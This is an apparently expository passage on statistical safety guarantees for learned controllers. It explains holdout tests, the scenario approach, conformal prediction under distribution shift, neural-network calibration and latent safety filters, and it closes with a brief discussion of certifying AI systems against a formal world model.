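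The list also helps a designer choose which risk to reduce first. Suppose the designer puts the chance of a wrong assumption at 1% for the norm bound, 0.1% for the noise and 0.1% for wear, and uses δ = 0.001. The total risk is then at most about 1.3%. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ lowers this limit to 1.2%, while halving the chance that the norm bound is wrong lowers it to 0.8%. The designer could also remove the norm bound altogether, as LoSBO does, if a Lipschitz constant for the same machine is easier to justify.

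When Fiedler and colleagues ran experiments with β = 2, they could trace the unsafe trials to this scaling factor because the theorem specified what it should have been. The failures disappeared when they used the correct value. An engineer who picks 2 because others did has no such value to compare it with, and after a crash would have to guess whether to change β, the kernel or the noise level.

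## Can a guarantee do without smoothness assumptions?

An engineer who doesn't trust any value of B can leave the learned model out of the guarantee and test the finished controller instead. Suppose the engineer freezes the cart's controller once learning has stopped. Each test run starts from a random position, lasts one minute and fails if the cart leaves [−1, 1]. The engineer then uses the number of failures to bound the violation probability V, the probability that one more such run fails. The calculation depends only on the failure count, so the rail can have any number of corners and dents.

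### Counting failures in fresh runs

Statisticians call this the holdout method, because the engineer holds some data back from the design and uses them only for the test. If V were equal to ε, the probability of at most k failures in M independent runs would be

Σⱼ C(M, j)·εʲ·(1 − ε)^(M − j), summed from j = 0 to k

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of M. After counting k failures, the engineer finds the largest ε for which this sum is still at least δ. A controller with a larger V would have had a probability below δ of doing so well. With confidence 1 − δ, V is therefore at most this ε, which is a two-layer guarantee.

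If no run fails, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^M, and the bound becomes

ε = 1 − δ^(1/M), which is at most ln(1/δ)/M

For ε = 0.01 at 99% confidence, the simpler expression gives 461 runs and the exact one gives 459. If the engineer allows one failure, the test needs 662 runs.

The engineer has to choose between these tests beforehand. Someone who plans 459 runs and extends the test to 662 after a failure has two chances to pass, so δ for the whole procedure can be as high as 0.02. An engineer who tests ten controllers and keeps one that passes should give each a tenth of δ, which raises the number of runs per controller to 691. If the engineer repairs a controller that failed, the old runs no longer count as fresh.

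A good controller can easily fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 500 runs is five times better than the test requires, but it has only a 40% chance of completing 461 runs without a failure.

### Confidence is cheap, but a small ε is not

Lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ raises the number of clean runs needed from 461 to 2,073, because only the logarithm of 1/δ enters the formula. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁹ instead, with δ still at 0.01, raises it to about 4.6 billion. At a minute each, 461 runs take less than eight hours, and 4.6 billion take almost 8,800 years.

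A better formula wouldn't help much. A controller that fails once in M runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing M runs without a failure. So M clean runs can't support a claim that V is far below 1/M unless the engineer adds other information about the machine.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach uses the same data for design and certification, whereas the holdout method reserves part of the data for testing. Suppose the engineer wants the smallest c such that the cart stays within [−c, c], and sets c to the largest distance from the centre that the cart reaches in N runs. A new run exceeds c only if the cart goes farther from the centre than in any of the N earlier runs. Each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the one that goes farthest, so the probability of exceeding c is at most 1/(N + 1), averaged over the random draw of the N runs as well as the new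 one.

The designer chooses p numbers to minimise an objective, subject to a constraint that must hold in each of N random scenarios. If the problem is convex, at most p of these are support scenarios, meaning that removing any one of them would change the solution. The solution can violate the constraint in a new scenario only if that scenario would have been a support scenario had it been included, so the average violation probability is at most p/(N + 1).

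Samari and colleagues state the two-layer version, which Campi and Garatti published in 2008. With confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most ε if

Σᵢ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to p − 1

This is the sum from the holdout test with p − 1 in place of k, so each extra design variable adds as many runs as allowing one more failure would. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, one variable requires 459 runs and ten require about 1,870. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ raises the requirement for ten variables to about 4,160 runs.

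The survey often uses single states as scenarios instead of whole runs, for instance to check a barrier condition at random points. Then ε limits the fraction of the state space where the condition may fail, which can be very different from the fraction of unsafe runs. If the condition fails only within 0.01 of the centre of the rail, it fails on 1% of the rail, but every run that ends at the centre enters that stretch.

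### How to spend 3,000 samples

If the problem isn't convex, the number of support scenarios can exceed p. A variant called wait-and-judge solves the problem first, then counts the support scenarios by removing each scenario in turn and solving again. Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the holdout method on two simulated systems, a Duffing oscillator (a nonlinear oscillator that can behave chaotically) and a quadrotor model with six state variables, using 3,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹. The task was to find a small set that contains the state at the end of a run, where ε is the limit on the probability that a new run ends outside it.

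| System | Method | ε | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | holdout, best split | 0.018 | 10–15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | wait-and-judge | 0.035 | about 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | holdout, best split | 0.019 | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | wait-and-judge | 0.051 | about 5.5 hours |

The best split for the oscillator used 1,500 samples to draw the set and 1,500 to test it, while the best for the quadrotor used 1,000 and 2,000. The two methods produced sets of about the same size, so the holdout method's better result didn't come from drawing a larger set. Extreme splits did badly. With only ten test samples, ε was 0.874, which is the value at this confidence level even when all ten pass. Picking the best of nine splits afterwards slightly breaks the rule about fresh data, but it only raises δ to 9 × 10⁻⁹.

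The scenario approach sometimes gives a tighter bound than the holdout method. In the example with the single number c, it could use all 3,000 runs and would give ε = 0.007, while a holdout test with 1,500 runs would give at best 0.014 at the same confidence. The holdout method has the advantage when the problem is non-convex or has many variables. It also doesn't depend on how the designer found the set or the controller, which makes it much easier to apply.

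### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a learned model's past errors to set a safety margin. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses this method.

1. Train a model of any kind on one set of data.
2. Collect n separate calibration runs, and give each run a score equal to the largest model error along it.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
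4. Design the controller to be safe for every model error of size up to q.

Suppose a new run is exchangeable with the n calibration runs, which means that shuffling all n + 1 runs would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. The barrier argument shows that the machine stays safe for the whole run whenever the score is at most q. A new run of length T therefore stays safe throughout with marginal probability at least 1 − α.

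If n is below (1 − α)/α, k exceeds n and the margin is infinite. For α = 0.01, the method therefore needs at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99, q is the largest score. The other two methods need 459 runs, but a marginal guarantee is weaker. With 99 runs, there can be a 37% chance that the actual probability of exceeding q is above 1%. Reducing this chance to 1% also takes 459 runs, because all three methods then rely on the worst run.

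In one simulation, a car has a target speed of 20 metres per second but must stay at least one second behind a car driving at 15. With α = 0.05 and runs of five seconds, one calibration set gave a margin of q = 0.102. A controller with this margin kept the required distance in 30 simulated runs, while one that used the learned model without a margin got too close.

Unlike the GP's band μ ± βσ, the margin q is a single number for the whole run. It doesn't widen where data are missing, because the method assumes new runs will visit the same kinds of places as the calibration runs.

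### Can the bound become a certainty?

Even with a Lipschitz constant, a holdout result such as ε = 0.01 doesn't prove that no run can fail. Dietrich and colleagues showed in their defence of two-layer guarantees that the tests can miss a narrow peak of failures with a height of L·ε^(1/d). A cone of height a and slope L has a base that fills a fraction (a/L)^d of a unit ball of starting states in d dimensions, and setting that fraction equal to ε gives the formula. Since ε shrinks like 1/M, where M is the number of test runs, halving the height in six dimensions takes 64 times as many runs.

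Samari and colleagues give the corresponding positive result. Every run is safe if m ≥ L·ρ, where m is the smallest safety margin in the tested runs and ρ is the largest distance from any starting state to the nearest tested one. This guarantee is certain if the tested starting states form a grid, but holds only at some confidence level if they are drawn at random, because ρ is then random too.

For the cart, proving that no run leaves the rail can take fewer runs than bounding the probability that one does. Suppose the cart starts anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], there is no noise, and moving the start by some distance changes the smallest margin of the run by at most that distance (L = 1). If five runs from −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 all stay at least 0.1 from the ends of the rail, no run can leave it, because every possible start is within 0.1 of one of those five. A holdout test needs 461 runs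 for a weaker, probabilistic claim. With six state variables, a grid with the same spacing has 15,625 points, but a coarser grid of 64 is enough if the margin in every run is at least 0.25.

So the argument doesn't rule out certainty for every machine. The size of the grid needed depends on L divided by the margin as well as on the number of dimensions. But L here describes a whole run and can be very large. In a chaotic system such as the Duffing oscillator, two runs that start almost together can end far apart. This doesn't affect the holdout bound. Noise also makes a grid harder to use, because each step adds a noise value that the grid would have to cover, and nobody can set those values on a real machine. The argument therefore applies most strongly to long, noisy runs with many state variables.

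### Test runs have to resemble real ones

Instead of smoothness, the three methods assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. Suppose a delivery drone fails exactly when it carries a heavy parcel, and 1% of its test flights carried one. Its violation probability in the test was 1%. If 20% of parcels are heavy in December, the probability rises to 20%, though neither the drone nor its controller has changed.

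The runs also have to be independent. If an engineer makes all 461 runs in one afternoon, they share the same temperature and much the same wear, so they provide little evidence about the machine in winter or about another machine of the same type. Run length matters too, because a test of one-minute runs from random starts doesn't cover a second minute that begins wherever the first one ended.

### A controller that changes its own data

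A more basic problem with the conformal recipe is that the calibration runs come from an old controller, and step 4 uses them to build a new one. The new controller may visit other states and apply other inputs, where the model's errors may be larger than q. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume exchangeability explicitly, so their theorem is correct, but changing the controller generally makes that assumption false.

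*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the margin itself causes the failure. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, which has the opposite sign. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which moves x away from 0, so every run is safe.

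The model's error stays within 1.34 in 90% of runs of length 2. The new controller uses this as its margin in a barrier condition, which requires the input u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. It therefore applies an input of at least 0.84, which moves x away from 0 according to the model but actually moves it towards 0, and every run becomes unsafe before a third of the time has passed. The larger input also increases the model's error, which is at least 2.5 from the start, almost twice the margin.

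Few engineers would use a model that gets the direction of the motor wrong, so this is an extreme case. The paper's simulated maze with 17 obstacles is a milder case. The margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once, on the original controller, covered it in 66.8%. Recalibrating after each update without allowing for the next change raised this to 87.2%. Yet none of these controllers hit an obstacle, so an invalid margin doesn't always lead to an accident. On a simulated pendulum, calibrating once worked well.

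### What it takes to handle the shift

The simplest remedy is to freeze the new controller and test it on fresh runs. This needs no further assumption about the dynamics, but the engineer has to run the controller before it has a guarantee. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to provide the guarantee before the controller runs, but each needs an extra assumption.

A designer can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble what the new controller will do. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention a version of this. The guaranteed probability then drops by a weighted average of distances between probability distributions. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of the runs changes when the new run swaps places with one calibration run. With 99 equally weighted runs and a distance of 0.05 for each, a 90% guarantee falls to about 85%. The designer has to know these distances,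 or an upper limit on them, before using the new controller.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds on methods that reweight the data using knowledge of how the distribution changes. It assumes that the designer already has a safe controller. According to the paper, the weights have been hard to calculate in high dimensions. Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. In the example with the wrong direction, the old controller never applied a positive input, so no weighting of its runs would show what positive inputs do.

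Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how far the controller may change in one update. Let r be the margin of the current controller and q the margin that its own runs call for. The next margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the model error along a run can grow per unit change in the margin. With r = 1, q = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid r′ is 0.615. If q stays at 0.5, the next update lowers the margin to 0.527. The designer approaches 0.5 gradually, collecting new runs after each update.

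This makes the guarantee depend on smoothness again. The explicit way to obtain κ uses Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, the model and the controller, and the resulting limit grows exponentially with the length of the run. The paper also lets the designer estimate the limit from data, but that estimate, like any estimate of L, has to rule out steep places that the data missed. The proof that the margin settles requires κ below 1/3. In the maze, where κ was 0.3, the margin covered the model error in 99.8% of runs, so the method was valid but conservative.

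The paper's confidence level applies to each update separately. The maze experiment had 20 updates with δ = 0.05, so the union bound on the probability that at least one update is invalid is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which leaves no guarantee that all of them are valid. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, the paper's formula would require at least 300 calibration runs per update, and the experiment used 200.

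Other people can also cause the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), by the same researchers, considers a car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk and keeps a safety radius around the prediction. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new driving plan changes the prediction errors from which the car computed its radius. The method starts with a large radius, such as two metres, and adjusts it after each batch of runs. It assumes that the initial radius is safe and that the pedestrian's movements have a Lipschitz constant with respect to the car's. The second assumption seems doubtful at a kerb, where a slightly slower car can make someone step into the road instead of waiting.

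*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin at which the distribution stops shifting. If the other agents react to a controller with margin q, and q is also the margin needed for those reactions, then the data match the controller. The method works only if such a margin exists and the search finds it, and the controllers tried during the search may not be safe.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) handles shifts that the controller doesn't cause by enlarging the prediction regions so that they remain valid when the other agents behave differently from those in the calibration data. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, this approach requires knowing exactly which set of distributions may occur. An engineer can't get that set from calibration data alone, because data from last summer don't show how much traffic will change next winter.

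### Why the test comes after learning

A holdout test can't protect the machine during the test. If the true violation probability is 10%, 461 runs would include about 46 failures, and an engineer who stops at the first failure would still have a crash after ten runs on average. During learning, the controller may change after every run, so each version would need its own test. The main advantage of a theorem with a valid norm bound over counting failures is that it covers every risky move, including the first.

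Running the trials in a simulator avoids the crashes. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, notes that the scenario approach can require millions of independent runs in practice and is therefore suited to simulators. A thousand processors, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would finish even 4.6 billion one-minute runs in just over three days.

But the result applies only to the simulator. If the probability of failure on the real machine differs from the simulated one by up to 0.001, the engineer can only claim that the real probability is below about 0.001, however many simulations they run. A test on the real machine doesn't have this gap, but it can rarely include more than a few thousand runs.

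Knowing the form of the equations can replace some of this data. Lavaei's own method uses repeated runs of one experiment, rather than independent runs from random starts, to find a barrier function and a controller, and it gives an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run over a fixed period. The dynamics must be polynomial, with a known list of terms that could appear in them, and the designer must have upper bounds on the mean and covariance of the noise. These assumptions are reasonable for a motor whose equations are known apart from a few coefficients, but not for a robot that collides with objects.

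An engineer can also use both kinds of guarantee on the same machine. A norm bound and a backup controller protect the cart during learning, and a holdout test then checks the finished controller without relying on the norm bound. If B was too small and the finished controller fails in 5% of runs, its chance of completing 461 runs without a failure is less than one in ten billion. After passing the test, the controller must stay frozen, because further learning would produce an untested controller.

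## Do the guarantees carry over to neural network models?

A holdout test works for any frozen controller, including one built on a neural network. Keeping a machine safe while its network is still learning is harder, because the controller needs an error bound like μ ± βσ, and the proof of that bound uses properties of kernel regression that a trained network lacks.

Engineers use networks anyway, because a GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements and GPs work poorly with many inputs. Vignola and colleagues switched to networks for their race car, whose model had 45 input variables.

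### Where the kernel proof stops

In kernel regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that don't depend on the measured values. That is why σ(x) can bound the error for a whole class of functions.

A neural network is a long formula with many parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the formula fits the data. Its prediction depends in a complicated way on the measured values, and also on the random starting parameters and on when training stops. In general, no formula gives the largest error the network can make at x for a stated class of functions, so there is no such value to multiply by β.

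One can compute a Lipschitz constant for the network, but it doesn't replace one for g. Suppose the cart has measured g at x₁. The error at another position x satisfies

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(x₁)| + |g(x₁) − μ(x₁)| + |μ(x₁) − μ(x)|

The measurement limits the second term and the network's Lipschitz constant limits the third. The first term depends on how fast the true g changes. In the earlier example, where a bump of 0.3 is hidden between measurements of zero, a network that predicts zero everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is wrong by 0.3 at the peak.

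### Assuming a calibrated model

Theories of safe model-based reinforcement learning usually deal with this by assumption. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, assume that some β exists for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β·σ(x, u) for all states x and inputs u

where f is the unknown dynamics. They call such a model calibrated. In the usual four-part theorem, this is the third part, the event from which safety follows. Here it becomes one of the assumptions. The rest of the theory then works for any kind of model, but it no longer gives a reason to believe that the band contains f.

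*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) uses a version of the calibration assumption that must hold after every update, and describes the assumption as very common. It names only one case where the assumption is known to hold, which is when the dynamics have a bounded norm in a known RKHS. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same case and mentions other calibrated models only as a possible extension. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls provable calibration of learned models in general a "challenging open question", especially when new data differ from the old.

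The safety theorems need a band that contains the truth at every state at once, including states that appear in no test set. The word "calibrated" can mislead here because forecasters often use it for a model whose 90% intervals contain the truth in 90% of test cases.

### Ensembles

The usual substitute for a calibrated model is an ensemble. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting parameters, then uses their average prediction as μ and their spread as σ. The predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so σ tends to grow away from the measurements, much as a GP's does.

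But the networks need not differ where they are wrong. In the example with the bump, they may all learn a nearly flat function. If their spread at the bump is 0.001, β has to be at least 300, and if they agree exactly, no β is large enough.

Researchers who use ensembles often acknowledge this. *Learning Barrier Certificates* presents its ensemble as a heuristic and argues that the model only has to extrapolate to states near the data, because each round of learning adds measurements in those states. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) adds a backup controller and concedes that an accurate model is a very strong assumption, since a model can only be good where data exist.

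Vignola and colleagues describe the neural version of their method as a heuristic, because nothing guarantees that at least one of its networks is close to the true dynamics everywhere. They used five networks and trained 25 times on each of five simulated tasks, including tasks with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They report that the expected cost stayed within its limit in every episode. MBPO, an older ensemble method without a safety margin, exceeded the limit in some tasks.

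The results are encouraging, but every run started from a model and controller already trained on stored data. For the real car, Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre controller.

### Kernels taken from a network

A designer can recover a proved β by freezing most of the network. The last layer typically computes a weighted sum θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₘφₘ(x), where the earlier layers supply the features φᵢ. If the features stay fixed, only the θᵢ remain to be learned, and this is kernel regression with the kernel

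k(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φₘ(x)φₘ(x′)

The betting argument then applies unchanged, provided that the designer fixed the features before collecting the data for the bound and that g is exactly a weighted sum of these features, with θ₁² + … + θₘ² at most B².

That is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a single feature, φ(x) = x, and the cart takes 100 measurements at 0.5. With B = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the half-width at −0.9 is only 0.025, although the cart has never been on that side of the rail. The squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 gives about 1.3 for the same data. The single-feature bound is narrow because it assumes g is a straight line through zero. If g can deviate from such a line by up to 0.1, the half-width at −0.9 has to grow to about 0.3. The designer also has to know this limit, which is as hard to find as B.

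The neural tangent kernel takes all the layers into account. If training moves the parameters p only slightly from their starting values p₀, the prediction is nearly linear in that change:

μ(x; p) ≈ μ(x; p₀) + ∇μ(x; p₀)·(p − p₀)

Here ∇μ lists how fast the prediction changes with each parameter. These rates act as fixed features, and their inner products define a kernel. The approximation becomes exact, and training amounts to kernel regression, when the layers are infinitely wide, the starting values are suitable and the training steps are small.

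A safety bound then requires a limit on the norm of g under the tangent kernel. That kernel depends on the network's architecture, so knowing the rail helps even less in setting this limit than it does with a Matérn kernel. Networks of practical size also change their features during training, which is a large part of their appeal, so a fixed kernel no longer describes them.

### Calibrating a network with fresh runs

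Conformal prediction works with any kind of model, including a neural network, as long as the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Hsu and Tsukamoto's theorem covers network models, but all four of their simulated examples learned the dynamics with sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a list of formulas.

They did use networks for other parts of the controller, such as the barrier function h for a car that had to drive around an obstacle. A trained barrier function usually breaks the barrier condition in some places. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore record the largest violation in each of a second set of calibration runs and use conformal prediction to set a limit ρ on it. The value of h at time t is then at least

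h(0)·e^(−γt) − ρ·(1 − e^(−γt))/γ

where γ is the rate at which the barrier condition lets h shrink. The failure probability is at most the sum of those for the model error and for ρ. The guarantee lapses once this expression turns negative. With h(0) = 0.5, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, that happens after 1.25 seconds.

### When the constraint is a classifier

A robot that works from camera images has no short list of state variables to plan with, so it can use a world model instead. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent, and another predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action.

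Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. They wanted to prevent failures such as spilling the contents of a bag, for which nobody can write down a condition like "x stays in [−1, 1]". The designer instead provides recordings with failure labels, and a classifier ℓ learns to give safe latents positive values and failures negative ones. The filter then computes

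V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), largest V(z′) that any action can achieve }

where z′ is the predicted next latent. (Training also uses a discount factor.) V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot would reach if it did its best to avoid failure. The filter lets an action through if V is above a small margin at the predicted next latent, and otherwise applies the action with the highest V. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user can change the constraint while the robot is running by supplying an image of what to avoid.

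"Safe" here means that the robot avoids the states that the classifier classifies as failures. Even with perfect predictions and an exact V, the bag could spill in a state classified as safe. If the robot enters the classified failure region in 1% of runs and the classifier misses a failure in a further 3%, the real failure rate is up to 4%. Better planning can reduce only the 1%. An engineer has to measure the 3% on new, correctly labelled runs with the filter on, because the filter changes which states the robot visits.

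### Detecting unfamiliar states

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for an action that its training data never covered. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden rectangle. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere.

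The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar states as a second kind of failure. Each network in an ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. So u is zero when every network predicts the same wide distribution because the outcome is random, and large when the networks predict narrow distributions in different places. The filter counts a state as a failure if ℓ is negative or u exceeds a threshold.

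Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on recorded runs. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that u will be below the threshold in most steps of another run from the same source. It limits false alarms on familiar states, but not how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones. An infinite threshold would also satisfy the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only this component, not the whole filter.

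In practice the calibration helped. In a test on a simulated car, with no failures in the training data, the filter with the calibrated threshold judged 5% of the truly unsafe states to be safe. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it judged 57% of them to be safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 runs, some safe and some not. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

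| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The second row shows the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which doesn't check for unfamiliar states. Adding that check cut failures by a third, but about 200 of the 1,000 runs still failed. Using the plain variance of the networks' predictions led to slightly fewer failures, but the arm left its task unfinished in many more runs.

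Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the older filter.

### What the encoder leaves out

The encoder sometimes discards the information that makes an action dangerous. If two images produce the same latent, the filter has to treat them alike, even when an action is safe in one scene and not in the other. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied this with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a maze. The maze contains a randomly placed block that the camera can see. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and labelled an action a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

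The comparison covered three encoders: the planner's own, which learned without hazard labels; a version trained jointly to predict those labels as well; and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. Each encoder had its own trained classifier, with a threshold set by conformal prediction so that the classifier should accept at most 2% of hazards.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as intended. But the filter that used the planner's encoder accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3% for the filter that used the separate encoder. The 2% is an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it while accepting many hazards of a rarer kind.

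Mootz and colleagues then built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. With the planner's encoder, the filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

They also prove a lower bound on the share of safe actions that a coarse filter must refuse. Such a filter groups similar latents and actions into cells and gives one answer per cell. To accept none of the recorded hazards, it must refuse every cell that contains one, including any safe actions there. This would rule out at least 96% of the safe actions with the planner's encoder and 44% with the separate one. The trained classifiers can make finer distinctions and refused 30% and 16% of them, respectively.

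Finally, they let the planner steer the ball in 150 episodes with each filter. The goal was reachable in 109 of these.

| Filter | Wall contacts | Block contacts | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 11% | 72% |
| Full state from the simulator | 3% | 0% | 74% |
| Planner's encoder | 1% | 3% | 39% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 0% | 1% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 6% | 1% | 72% |

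The separate encoder prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, though it allowed more wall contacts than the other filters. The conformal theorem doesn't cover these episodes, because the planner proposes different actions from the random ones used for calibration. Even if it did, it would only limit the risk of each action to 2%. An episode can have 60 actions, so the union bound gives no guarantee for a whole episode.

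### Certifying AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying advanced AI systems in general by an argument of this form. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

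In the four-part theorem, the specification corresponds to the safety constraint. The third part states that the true dynamics lie within the range the model allows, and the world model would have to supply it. The verifier derives the fourth part from the third. For the cart, proving the third part required a norm bound on one function of one variable.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof would also need very accurate data about the world's current state. The proposal partly answers this by letting the world model include uncertainty, so a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. A crude model can still contain the truth if it allows a wide enough range of outcomes. But if the range is too wide, no useful action passes the test, as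 happened with the cart when its error bound was too large.

The proposal seems most promising where people designed the environment to follow known rules. If an AI system writes software, for example, the world model can be the definition of the programming language, which is exact as long as the hardware works. Physical systems are much harder. Samari and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the mismatch between a model identified from data and the true dynamics "remains difficult to quantify", and that this restricts such methods mainly to linear systems and certain classes of nonlinear ones.
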